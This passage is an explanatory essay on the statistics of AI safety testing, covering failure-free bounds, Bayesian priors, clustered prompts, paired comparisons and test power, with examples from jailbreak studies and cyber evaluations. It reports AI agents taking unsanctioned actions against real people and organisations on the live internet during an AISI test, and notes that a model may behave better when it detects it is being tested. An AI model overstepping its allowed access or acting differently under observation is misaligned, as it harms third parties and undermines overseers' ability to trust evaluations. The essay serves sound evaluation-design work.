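Two people who agree on the costs can still disagree about how many clean cases are enough, because they start with different beliefs about the failure rate. By the same formula, with an elevated rate of 1%, a developer who starts with odds of nine to one that the rate is acceptable needs 478 clean cases, while a sceptic who starts with odds of nine to one against needs 1,351.

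Kaur uses 100,000 independent cases as an illustrative limit on how many anyone could run. A test of that size with no failures can't even halve the odds that a model has an elevated failure rate if that rate is below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. She doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good estimates. Where a category of failure might be that rare, she wants developers to state that clean tests can't certify safety in that category and to name the other evidence they rely on.

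### How much depends on the two hypotheses?

Every row except the one for false certification depends on the acceptable rate. The table below varies that rate and keeps the elevated rate at 0.1% and the test at 520 prompts.

| Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio, clean test | Likelihood ratio, one failure | Crossing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.10% |
| 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.13% |
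| 0.01% | 0.63 | 6.27 | 0.25% |
| 0 | 0.59 | infinite | none |

The pessimistic half of Kaur's argument still holds after the change. A clean test of 520 prompts is weak evidence against a failure rate of 0.1%, however low the acceptable rate is. This is because the likelihood ratio can't fall below the false-certification probability, which is 0.59.

The comparison with a single failure is much more sensitive to the two rates chosen. One failure barely helps distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.09%, but it disproves a claim that the system never fails. The required sample size also depends on the rates. Cutting the odds of an elevated rate of 1% by a factor of ten takes 255 failure-free cases if the acceptable rate is 0.1%, 458 if it is 0.5% and 2,281 if it is 0.9%. A developer who publishes a likelihood ratio should therefore fix both rates before the test and publish them too.

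Using two exact rates is also a simplification, since the true rate could be anything. The 520 prompts without a failure barely count against a rate of 0.1%, but they almost rule out a rate of 2%. They would therefore count more heavily against a hypothesis that covered every rate from 0.1% upwards than against Kaur's version. How much more depends on how plausible the higher rates were before the test.

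Some tests distinguish unsafe models from safe ones far better than a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people or programs attack a model and adapt to its answers. Suppose a red team would succeed in 90% of its campaigns against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. One failed campaign then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If an unsafe model failed on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, a fixed test would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no failures to give the same ratio. But if the red team would succeed in 85% of its campaigns against a safe model, five failed campaigns in a row would be weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign in the first case. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

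A campaign counts as one case however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. The red team can measure the 90% only by attacking a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a rate. The 90% will be too high if the model under test detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and doesn't claim it is new. Her contribution is to apply Hanley and Lippman-Hand's result to the design of AI tests. She works at APIsec Research Labs, which is part of a security company, and such companies have an interest in how developers test. But the formulas are easy to check, and the figures in her two tables follow from them. The doubtful parts are the failure rates she assumes and her assumption that cases are independent, which is often untrue of real test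 suites.

### Aircraft and self-driving cars

Engineers met the same problem decades earlier, when computers began controlling aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement that a system have a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the average wait would still be 114 years, and fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

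Repairing each fault as it appears lowers a program's failure rate, but each remaining fault takes longer to find than the last. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, the failure rate per input dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, finding the final fault before the program met the requirement would alone take about 340,000 years. Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that confidence in a repair seems to require a long run without failures afterwards, so engineers would still need a long failure-free test.

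Redundancy looks more promising. If three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails independently once in a million executions, the whole system will fail about three times in a trillion. But it is hard to show that the failures are independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and shared failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that rare shared failures can go undetected in any practical test. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years will probably show no shared failure.

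The chance that several components all fail can be bounded without assuming that they fail independently, but the bound is weaker. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, describes a 2020 method that does this by adding up the components' failure-free tests. Suppose an AI system does harm only if two safeguards both fail, and each has passed all 520 of its tests. The method gives an upper limit of about 3/1,040, or 0.29%, on the chance that both fail. Multiplying the two safeguards' separate limits, which assumes independence, would give 0.003%.

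*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The American death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the fleet about 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years, assuming that the cars are about as safe as human drivers. Test driving is more practical for injuries because they are more common, and about 4 million miles without one would show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

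### Can earlier evidence tighten the limit?

The calculations so far leave out evidence other than miles driven, such as design reviews, simulations and experience with similar systems. People always have some evidence of this kind before they put a car on the road, and a Bayesian analysis can include it in its prior.

A vague prior adds little to the evidence from the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that, under one version of complete ignorance, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of failing before it has run for as long again. The same applies to prompts under the uniform prior from the previous section. After 520 clean answers, the chance of at least one failure in the next 521 answers is one half.

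Different vague priors can also give different results from the same data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this point and argues for priors that use all the available information. For 520 cases with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57% with the uniform prior and 0.37% with the Jeffreys prior. The expected number of failures in a million uses is about 1,900 with the uniform prior and 960 with the Jeffreys prior.

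A strong prior has the opposite fault, because it can produce the conclusion by itself. Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone must believe before a test in order to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In their examples, the person must already give the system a 46% to 50% chance of lasting that long.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They object to full prior distributions because people can rarely justify every detail, and those details affect the answer when there are few or no failures. An assessor instead states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%". The method then considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the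 one that gives the least reassuring result.

For a clean test, the least reassuring prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.01% and the other 10% just above the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the rate it refers to and p for the rate to rule out. After n clean cases, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

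To reach 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, the assessor needs 830 clean cases, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary 95% limit. The saving depends entirely on the 90%. Starting from 50% confidence takes 3,270 cases and starting from 10% takes 5,710, so a cautious prior can make the requirement stricter. (The two kinds of 95% also mean different things, as Zhao and colleagues point out, although people make decisions with either.)

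After 520 clean cases, confidence rises from 90% to 93.5%, so nearly all of it was there before the test. A single failure would reduce it to about 1% if the assessor allows for true rates as low as one in a million, because the least reassuring prior then puts the 90% at that rate, where a failure would be extremely unlikely. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the approach could reduce road testing to a feasible amount for a car if confidence in it is already relatively high.

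The assessor therefore has to justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues would look at similar systems that passed the same checks and base it on the share that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. They would reduce the figure to allow for doubts about the data, and simulations without failures could raise it. Their approach best suits simple safety mechanisms, such as one that stops a car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods even when the main software relies on machine learning. Some assessors of nuclear protection software also give weight to the possibility that it contains no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out that possibility for driving software, which depends on imperfect machine learning.

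Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a development method's past successes can support much confidence in its next system. If the method has produced five successful systems out of five, and the assessor began with no view of the method, the chance that the next system will also succeed is 6/7. That leaves a 14% chance of failure even if the new system is similar to the old ones, and they know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the system, which may not match the system in use.

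Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the money available. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, and they thought this made doubts about the test equipment and the method for judging each output more important. For example, if an automatic grader catches only 80% of failures and flags none in 520 outputs, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 0.72%, instead of the 0.57% it would be if the grader caught every failure.

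## How many independent cases does a test set contain?

The limits in the previous section treat every prompt as a separate chance to fail. But a tester who needs 250 prompts rarely has 250 separate ideas, and it is quicker to write 25 templates, each with a different pretext for asking, and put ten requests into each. A chatbot that detects one pretext will probably refuse all ten prompts built on it, and those ten refusals provide less information than ten refusals of unrelated prompts would. Running the same prompt several times similarly inflates the count.

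The effective sample size of a set of dependent cases is the number of independent cases that would provide as much information. For these 250 prompts, it could be anywhere from 25 to 250.

### Running the same case again

The first section split the variance of a score into differences between cases, Var(x), and the model's own randomness within a case, E[σ²]. If a tester runs each of n independent cases K times, averaging the K runs divides the second part by K:

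Var(score) = Var(x)/n + E[σ²]/(nK)

Only new cases can reduce the first term.

When each run either fails or passes, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. The share of this total that comes from differences between cases, ρ, is also the correlation between two runs of the same case. The table assumes a failure rate of 5% and ρ = 0.5.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Answers | Standard error | Effective sample size |
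|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 4.9 points | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.6 points | 36 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 3.5 points | 40 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 2.7 points | 67 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.5 points | 200 |

Extra runs can still be the best use of money when new cases are expensive. If a new case costs c times as much as another run, the most efficient number of runs per case is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). For example, if ρ = 0.5 and an expert-written prompt costs 100 times as much as a run, the most efficient number is ten runs per prompt. The tester should then average the runs for each prompt and compute the standard error from the n averages. Miller warns that computing it from all nK answers treats repeated runs as independent draws.

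Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness from a model's answers, unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that lower temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next word. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always answers a question correctly if its chance of being right was above one half, and always incorrectly if it was below. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and reruns can't reduce the variance between questions.

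Testing at temperature 0 can also change the score. Chatbot B from the first section fails 5% of the time on every prompt. If temperature 0 always produced its more common kind of answer, it would pass on every prompt.

### How often do answers change?

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the 20 answers received more than one label for between 18% and 28% of the requests.

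Mixing temperatures accounts for some of this. At temperature 1 alone, 13% to 24% of requests received more than one label across five answers. At temperature 0 the figure was still 5% to 12%, although the model should then give the same answer every time. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic and partly to the judge. One model, Qwen 2.5, gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, and for nine of those requests the judge gave the identical answers different labels. Using three labels also adds to the variation, since counting partial help as a refusal cuts the average share of requests with changing labels from 25% to 11%.

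These percentages can't be used directly as an error bar, because they rise with the number of answers sampled per request. A request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time has an 18% chance of getting at least one in 20 tries. The variance formula is more useful. Suppose one fifth of the requests get a harmful answer half the time and the rest always get the same answer. E[σ²] is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. In a single pass, this randomness contributes a standard error of 0.8 points with 876 requests, where most of it cancels out, and 5 points with 20 requests.

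Larsen recommends sampling several answers to each request and treating the most common label as the correct one. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the label of a single answer matched the most common of five labels 90% of the time. For safety, though, the most common label is a poor standard, because a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions in two answers out of five would pass. The share of harmful answers would include those two.

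The unstable requests also clustered by topic. In an exploratory breakdown, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material had fewer than 16 matching answers out of 20, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

### Prompts from the same template

Prompts that share a topic or a template form a cluster. Let m be the number of prompts in each cluster, and let ρ now stand for the intra-cluster correlation, the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same cluster. It is 0 if sharing a topic or template makes no difference and 1 if all prompts in a cluster always have the same outcome.

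The variance of the number of failures in a cluster is the sum of m variances, one for each prompt, and m(m − 1) covariances, each of them ρ times as large as a variance. This makes it 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent prompts. Statisticians call this factor the design effect, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

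The same formula applies to repeated runs, with K in place of m. For 250 prompts from 25 templates, m is 10. The last column assumes a failure rate of 5%.

| Intra-cluster correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 250 | 1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 132 | 1.9 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 68 | 2.7 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 45 | 3.2 points |
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 4.4 points |

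Even a correlation of 0.1 removes almost half of the information. Larger clusters increase the loss. In Kaur's example of 25 prompts per template, the same correlation removes about 70%. Clustering also weakens the evidence from a clean result, because it makes an unsafe system more likely to show no failures. With a correlation of 1, a clean test of the 250 prompts would support an upper limit of 11.3% on the failure rate instead of 1.2%.

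The formula assumes that all templates produce the same number of prompts. If one template produced 130 of the 250 prompts and the other 24 produced five each, the average would still be ten, but at a correlation of 0.1 the effective sample size would fall from 132 to about 32. Reusing the same ten requests in every template can also reduce the effective sample size, because prompts then resemble others with the same request as well as others from the same template. If the request alone decided the outcome, the set would contain only ten independent cases.

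Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into an exact interval, because that method needs a whole number of independent trials. She would publish the exact interval computed from the nominal count next to one from a method that directly models the dependence between cases.

### The clustered standard error

A tester seldom knows the intra-cluster correlation in advance. The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for related questions, takes the dependence from the results themselves. For each cluster, the tester subtracts the overall score from every outcome, adds up the differences and squares the total. Adding these squares over all clusters, taking the square root and dividing by n gives, to a close approximation:

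SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) ]² )

Here s_ic is the outcome of prompt i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall score. Within a cluster, the differences between s_ic and s̄ cancel if the outcomes are unrelated and add up if the outcomes agree.

Suppose the 250 prompts produce ten failures, a score of 4%. The simple standard error is 1.2 points wherever the failures occur. The clustered standard error is 1.0 point if the failures fall in ten different templates and 2.7 points if two templates have five each. It rises to 3.9 points if all ten come from one template, because the tester has then found one bad template in 25 rather than ten separate failures.

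Miller compared the two formulas on results from Anthropic's models, using tests of ability rather than safety. DROP asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Its clustered standard error was three times the simple one, which implies an effective sample size of about 1,000. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger. MGSM has the same structure as the template example, with 250 mathematics problems each given in ten languages. Its clustered error was 1.88 times the simple one, which implies an intra-cluster correlation of about 0.28. If results on prompts from the same safety template were equally correlated, the 250 prompts in the template example would give about as much information as 70 independent ones.

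The clustered formula is still reliable only when the number of clusters is large. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which each cluster had its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the model's overall rate. In small sets, neither the simple nor the clustered formula gave intervals with the stated coverage. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which ignore clusters, also had the wrong coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian analysis that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

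Two features of the simulation favoured that result. The Bayesian analysis assumed the same distributions that had generated the data, as in the earlier, simpler experiment. The clustering was also strong. The settings imply an average intra-cluster correlation of about 0.6, twice the figure for MGSM.

But the clustered formula has a weakness that doesn't depend on those choices. If each template either always fails or never fails, and 5% of all possible templates fail, the clustered interval from 25 templates is the same as the textbook interval for 25 cases, which contains the true rate only about 72% of the time.

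### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model gives each cluster its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution. *HiBayES*, a software framework from the AI Security Institute, applies such models to evaluations with several levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas. The institute developed it partly because agent tests are expensive. Solving a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens, so testers often have only a few runs of each.

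Suppose a tester runs each of many tasks four times, and the agent does something unsafe in two of the four runs of one task. Taken alone, the task has a failure rate of 50%, with a very wide error bar. Merging all tasks into one average would give a narrow error bar but hide any differences between them. A hierarchical model does something in between, known as partial pooling, and pulls each task's estimate towards the average of all tasks. If the tasks' failure rates follow a Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration d, the estimate for a task with f failures in K runs is:

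(f + dμ)/(K + d)

Partial pooling gives the task's own results a weight of K/(K + d) and the overall average the rest. A large concentration d means that tasks are alike, and the intra-cluster correlation is 1/(1 + d). The table compares partial pooling with a separate analysis of each task under a uniform prior, for an average of 10% and d = 10.

| Unsafe runs | Observed share | 95% interval, task alone | Pooled estimate | 95% interval, pooled |
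|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 0.5% to 52% | 7% | 0.2% to 25% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 15% to 85% | 21% | 5% to 45% |

With 20 unsafe runs in 40, the pooled estimate would be 42%, because the task's own data would then have 80% of the weight. A full analysis estimates the average and the concentration from the same results, so its intervals would be somewhat wider than these. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which examines whether testers can end an evaluation early, pools results from several test settings in this way to settle comparisons that are inconclusive on their own.

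The narrower intervals assume what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the tester has no reason to expect one task to be more dangerous than another. If the task with two failures is the only one that gives the agent access to a payment system, pulling its estimate down to 21% could hide a real danger. The tester should then group such tasks separately or include payment access in the statistical model as a known difference, and publish the raw counts either way. The assumed shape of the distribution also matters. On GAIA, a test of AI assistants in which AI models solved many tasks either always or never, the institute found that a statistical model allowing extra variation between tasks fitted better than a plain binomial one.

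Partial pooling improves the estimates for individual tasks. It doesn't add tasks, so the uncertainty about tasks outside the test remains.

The institute reports that HiBayES showed no meaningful difference between two models in cases where standard significance tests did. The models' true abilities are unknown, so this doesn't show which method is right. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues are better evidence for hierarchical models, because the true rates were known.

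### Prompts, responses, actions and runs

A tester also has to decide what counts as one case. Kaur discusses an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. Four prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting each prompt as one case gives an exact 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%.

The rate per response is closer to what users experience, but Kaur points out that nobody can calculate it from the published figures. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Dividing the 4 prompts by the 1,640 responses would mix the two units and give a falsely narrow interval of 0.07% to 0.62%.

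The rate per prompt is also useful, since an attacker can try the same prompt repeatedly, but it depends on the number of tries. A prompt that works 10% of the time has a 41% chance of producing at least one harmful response in five tries, and a 99.5% chance in 50.

A more recent example comes from the AI Security Institute, whose cyber tests in July 2026 led to a security incident. The technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, covers 122 attempts at two challenges. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

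An error bar for 19 actions in 122 runs would be meaningless, because one run can contain several actions and an agent that has taken one may well be more likely to take another. Counting runs that contain at least one action is safer. There were ten such runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%.

Even that interval is doubtful. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the test involved seven models and that both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs. The 8.2% is an average over very different systems and doesn't describe any one of them. If each model had about 17 runs, the rate for Mythos 5 would be around 50%. The runs also may not have been independent, since some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

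### When the trained model is the case

Developers often make claims about a training method, for example that a new kind of safety training reduces harmful answers. Such a claim covers every model the method could produce, so a single trained model is one case, however many prompts it answers.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much such models differ. They started with 75 public models of 1 billion parameters each, three trained on each of 25 sets of training data. The three models in each group differed only in their random seed, which fixes a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They then gave every model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times.

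Pairs of models from the same original run failed to refuse each prompt at similar rates, with an average correlation of 0.98 after correction for sampling noise. The average was 0.81 for models from separate runs on the same data, barely higher than the 0.78 for models trained on different data. Models from repeated runs with the same seed correlated at only 0.84, which suggests that tiny numerical differences during training are enough to change which prompts a model fails to refuse.

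The overall failure rate depended more on the data, which explained about half of its variance between models, although the 95% interval for that share runs from 12% to 70%. Estimating the average failure rate for a set of training data from a single model gave a standard error of 3.4 points. The choice of 3,212 prompts can contribute at most about 0.9 points, so adding prompts would hardly help. Testing three models from separate runs reduced the standard error to 2.0 points.

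These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and all of them come from one family. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, and a check against human labels lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. When humans labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models, models from the same run still agreed more closely, so the judge's errors are unlikely to explain the main result.

The error bar for a model that a developer has already released should not include this variation between training runs, because users will only interact with that model. The variation matters when the developer trains a replacement. In the experiment, the prompts that most often broke one model broke models from other runs on the same data about 7% less often, so a small set of the old model's known failures may make a retrained model look slightly safer than it is.

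## Can a small test set show that one system is safer than another?

Showing that a retrained model is safer than the old version takes more data than putting a limit on one model's failure rate, because both scores contain errors and the difference between the two failure rates is usually smaller than the larger rate.

### Separate cases and shared cases

Suppose chatbots A and B each answer 60 prompts. A fails on 12 (20%) and B on 5 (8.3%), a difference of 11.7 percentage points. If each chatbot had its own randomly chosen prompts, the two scores vary independently and their variances add:

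SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The standard errors are 5.2 points for A and 3.6 for B, so the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points. The textbook 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 24.0 points, so it doesn't quite rule out that the chatbots are equally safe.

The tester can do better by giving both chatbots the same 60 prompts. Some prompts are hard for any chatbot, and a set with many of them raises both scores, which leaves the difference less affected. Miller gives the formula for this paired comparison, where r is the correlation between the two systems' results across prompts:

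SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

To find r, the tester needs the results prompt by prompt:

| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 4 | 8 |
| A passes | 1 | 47 |

The correlation here is 0.45, which reduces the standard error to 4.8 points and narrows the interval to 2.3–21.0 points. Each chatbot would have needed about 104 separate prompts for the same precision. Sharing prompts would not improve precision if the correlation were zero, and would widen the interval if it were negative.

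Miller expects even unrelated models' scores to be positively correlated and calls the resulting gain in precision "free". He recommends that developers publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. An outsider who has only the two overall scores can't calculate a confidence interval for the paired difference.

Chance variation in A's answers is independent of chance variation in B's, so only the predictable part of each result can be correlated. Sampling several answers to each prompt averages out some of the chance variation, which makes a paired comparison more precise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to under 8.

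### McNemar's exact test

The textbook interval is unreliable for small counts, but an exact test exists for paired results. McNemar's test ignores the 51 prompts on which the chatbots had the same outcome, since these don't favour either one. If the chatbots have the same failure rate, each of the other nine prompts is equally likely to have gone against A or against B, like a coin toss. Eight of the nine went against A. The probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is:

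p = 2 × [C(9, 8) + C(9, 9)] / 2⁹ = 20/512 = 0.039

This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the systems don't differ. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Fisher's exact test, described below, treats the same scores as if they came from separate prompts and gives a p-value of 0.11.

A set of mostly safe answers also gives the test little information. If the chatbots' labels differ on only five prompts and A does worse on all five, the p-value is 0.063. The minimum for significance is six differing prompts, all in the same direction, whether the set has 60 prompts or 6,000.

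### Six runs in ten against three in ten

After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that this checkpoint completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

These runs aren't paired, because nothing connects the fourth run of one model to the fourth run of the other. Fisher's exact test suits such data. It takes the total of nine completed attacks as given and asks how they would divide between the models if both had the same success rate. The probability that exactly k of them belong to Mythos Preview is

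C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

The probabilities for six or more add up to 0.185. A gap of the same size in GPT-5.5's favour is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37.

Two equally capable models would often produce a gap this large. This doesn't mean that the models are equally capable, or that there is a 37% chance that they are. Newcombe's interval, which combines the two systems' Wilson intervals, runs from a 12-point lead for GPT-5.5 to a 60-point lead for Mythos Preview, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a very large one.

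A Bayesian analysis appears more conclusive, giving a 90% probability, with uniform priors, that Mythos Preview has the higher success rate on this attack. Part of the contrast arises because 90% is the probability that its rate is higher, whatever the size of the gap. The rest comes from the priors. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with priors that lean as far as possible against the observed difference. With those priors, the probability falls to 81.5%, which is one minus Fisher's one-sided p-value of 0.185.

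Fisher's test is also cautious because counts are whole numbers. If both models completed half of their attempts in the long run, a test with ten runs each would give a false significant result only 1.3% of the time, instead of the permitted 5%. This caution makes real differences harder to detect. GPT-5.5 completed 3 of its 10 runs, so Mythos Preview would have needed to complete 9 of 10 for the difference to be significant.

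### Which interval for a difference?

Bowyer and colleagues extended their coverage simulations to pairs of models. When the two models answered separate questions, the textbook interval for the difference between them did poorly in small sets, containing the true value far less often than it should. An interval derived from Fisher's test had at least the stated coverage but was too wide. The Bayesian interval came close to the stated coverage at every size. To compute it, they drew many values from each model's updated Beta distribution, subtracted one model's values from the other's, and took the middle 95% of the differences.

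For models tested on the same questions, the simulations also drew a correlation for each pair of models, usually positive. The paired textbook interval and the bootstrap performed badly on small sets, and the Bayesian intervals again performed best. The paper recommends a Bayesian method that models the correlation, or the simpler unpaired version if that is too much work. As before, the main simulations favoured the Bayesian methods because they drew the true rates from those methods' own priors.

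If two chatbots each answer all 20 test prompts safely, the textbook 95% confidence interval for the difference in their safety rates has zero width, while Newcombe's runs from −16 to +16 percentage points.

### Power

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If two models' true success rates were 60% and 30%, ten runs of each would produce a significant result by Fisher's test only 12% of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80% power would take roughly 40 to 50 runs of each.

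For separate cases, the approximate number that each system needs is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

Here z_α depends on the allowed rate of false alarms and z_β on the power. They are 1.645 and 0.842 for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. A one-sided test checks for a difference in only one direction, such as an improvement.

Kaur applies this to a developer who claims to have halved a 1% failure rate. Testing the claim takes about 3,679 prompts per system, or 4,670 if the test must also be able to detect an increase in the failure rate.

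When failure rates are low, detecting a halving takes about 37/p test cases per system, where p is the higher rate. By the rule of three, 3/p cases with no failures are enough to bound a single system's rate at p. The comparison takes more because the tester must observe enough failures to tell the two rates apart, on average about 37 from the worse system and 18 from the better one. Testing both systems on the same prompts reduces the number needed, but the tester would still need more than 1,200 prompts even if every prompt that broke the new system had also broken the old one.

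Kaur simulated tests with the sizes of eight public suites and found that none reached 80% power for this comparison:

| Prompts per system | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 250 | 14.9% |
| 400 | 18.7% |
| 520 | 22.6% |
| 2,100 | 59.3% |

At a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power to detect a halving.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 520 prompts per system, the observed gap must be at least about 0.9 points to be significant in a one-sided test. The true gap is 0.5 points, so a developer who announces only significant improvements will exaggerate them.

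A few runs can be enough to show a very large difference between systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated network attack in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that weren't cut short, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.011 for the difference between it and GPT-6.2 Astra. But a setup error gave both Astra models more access than the researchers intended, so the comparison is fair only if Sol started with the same access.

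### When a test finds no significant difference

A p-value of 0.37 from a small test is very weak evidence that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. The strength of such evidence depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, and small tests usually have little.

Kaur's test of 520 prompts would show no significant difference 95% of the time if the two systems were equally safe, and 77% of the time if one failed half as often as the other. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely would, after seeing no significant difference, raise the probability of equal safety from 50% to 55%. If the test had 80% power to detect that difference in failure rates, the same result would raise it to 83%.

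A small or easy test can hide a gap between two systems, as happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the earlier version of Mythos Preview really was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the later version is much better at developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Many of the first benchmarks couldn't show this because both models were already near the maximum score. Running those benchmarks more times would have helped little, but harder benchmarks revealed the gap.

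Researchers meet the same difficulty when they compare people with and without AI help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was completing the whole core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

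Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. Newcombe's interval for the effect of AI runs from a reduction of 9.9 percentage points to an increase of 6.9, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the completion rate. By the normal approximation, a trial of this size had about a 27% chance of detecting a doubling. The small number of completions limits this comparison more than the number of participants does.

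Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to the pooled results of the individual tasks, which far more people completed than the whole sequence. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and a moderate reduction. This doesn't contradict the main result, which measured completion of the whole sequence. The pooled analysis gets more information out of the same 153 people, but it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another. The researchers also chose it after the trial, so it is better as a reason for a further study than as proof of a benefit.

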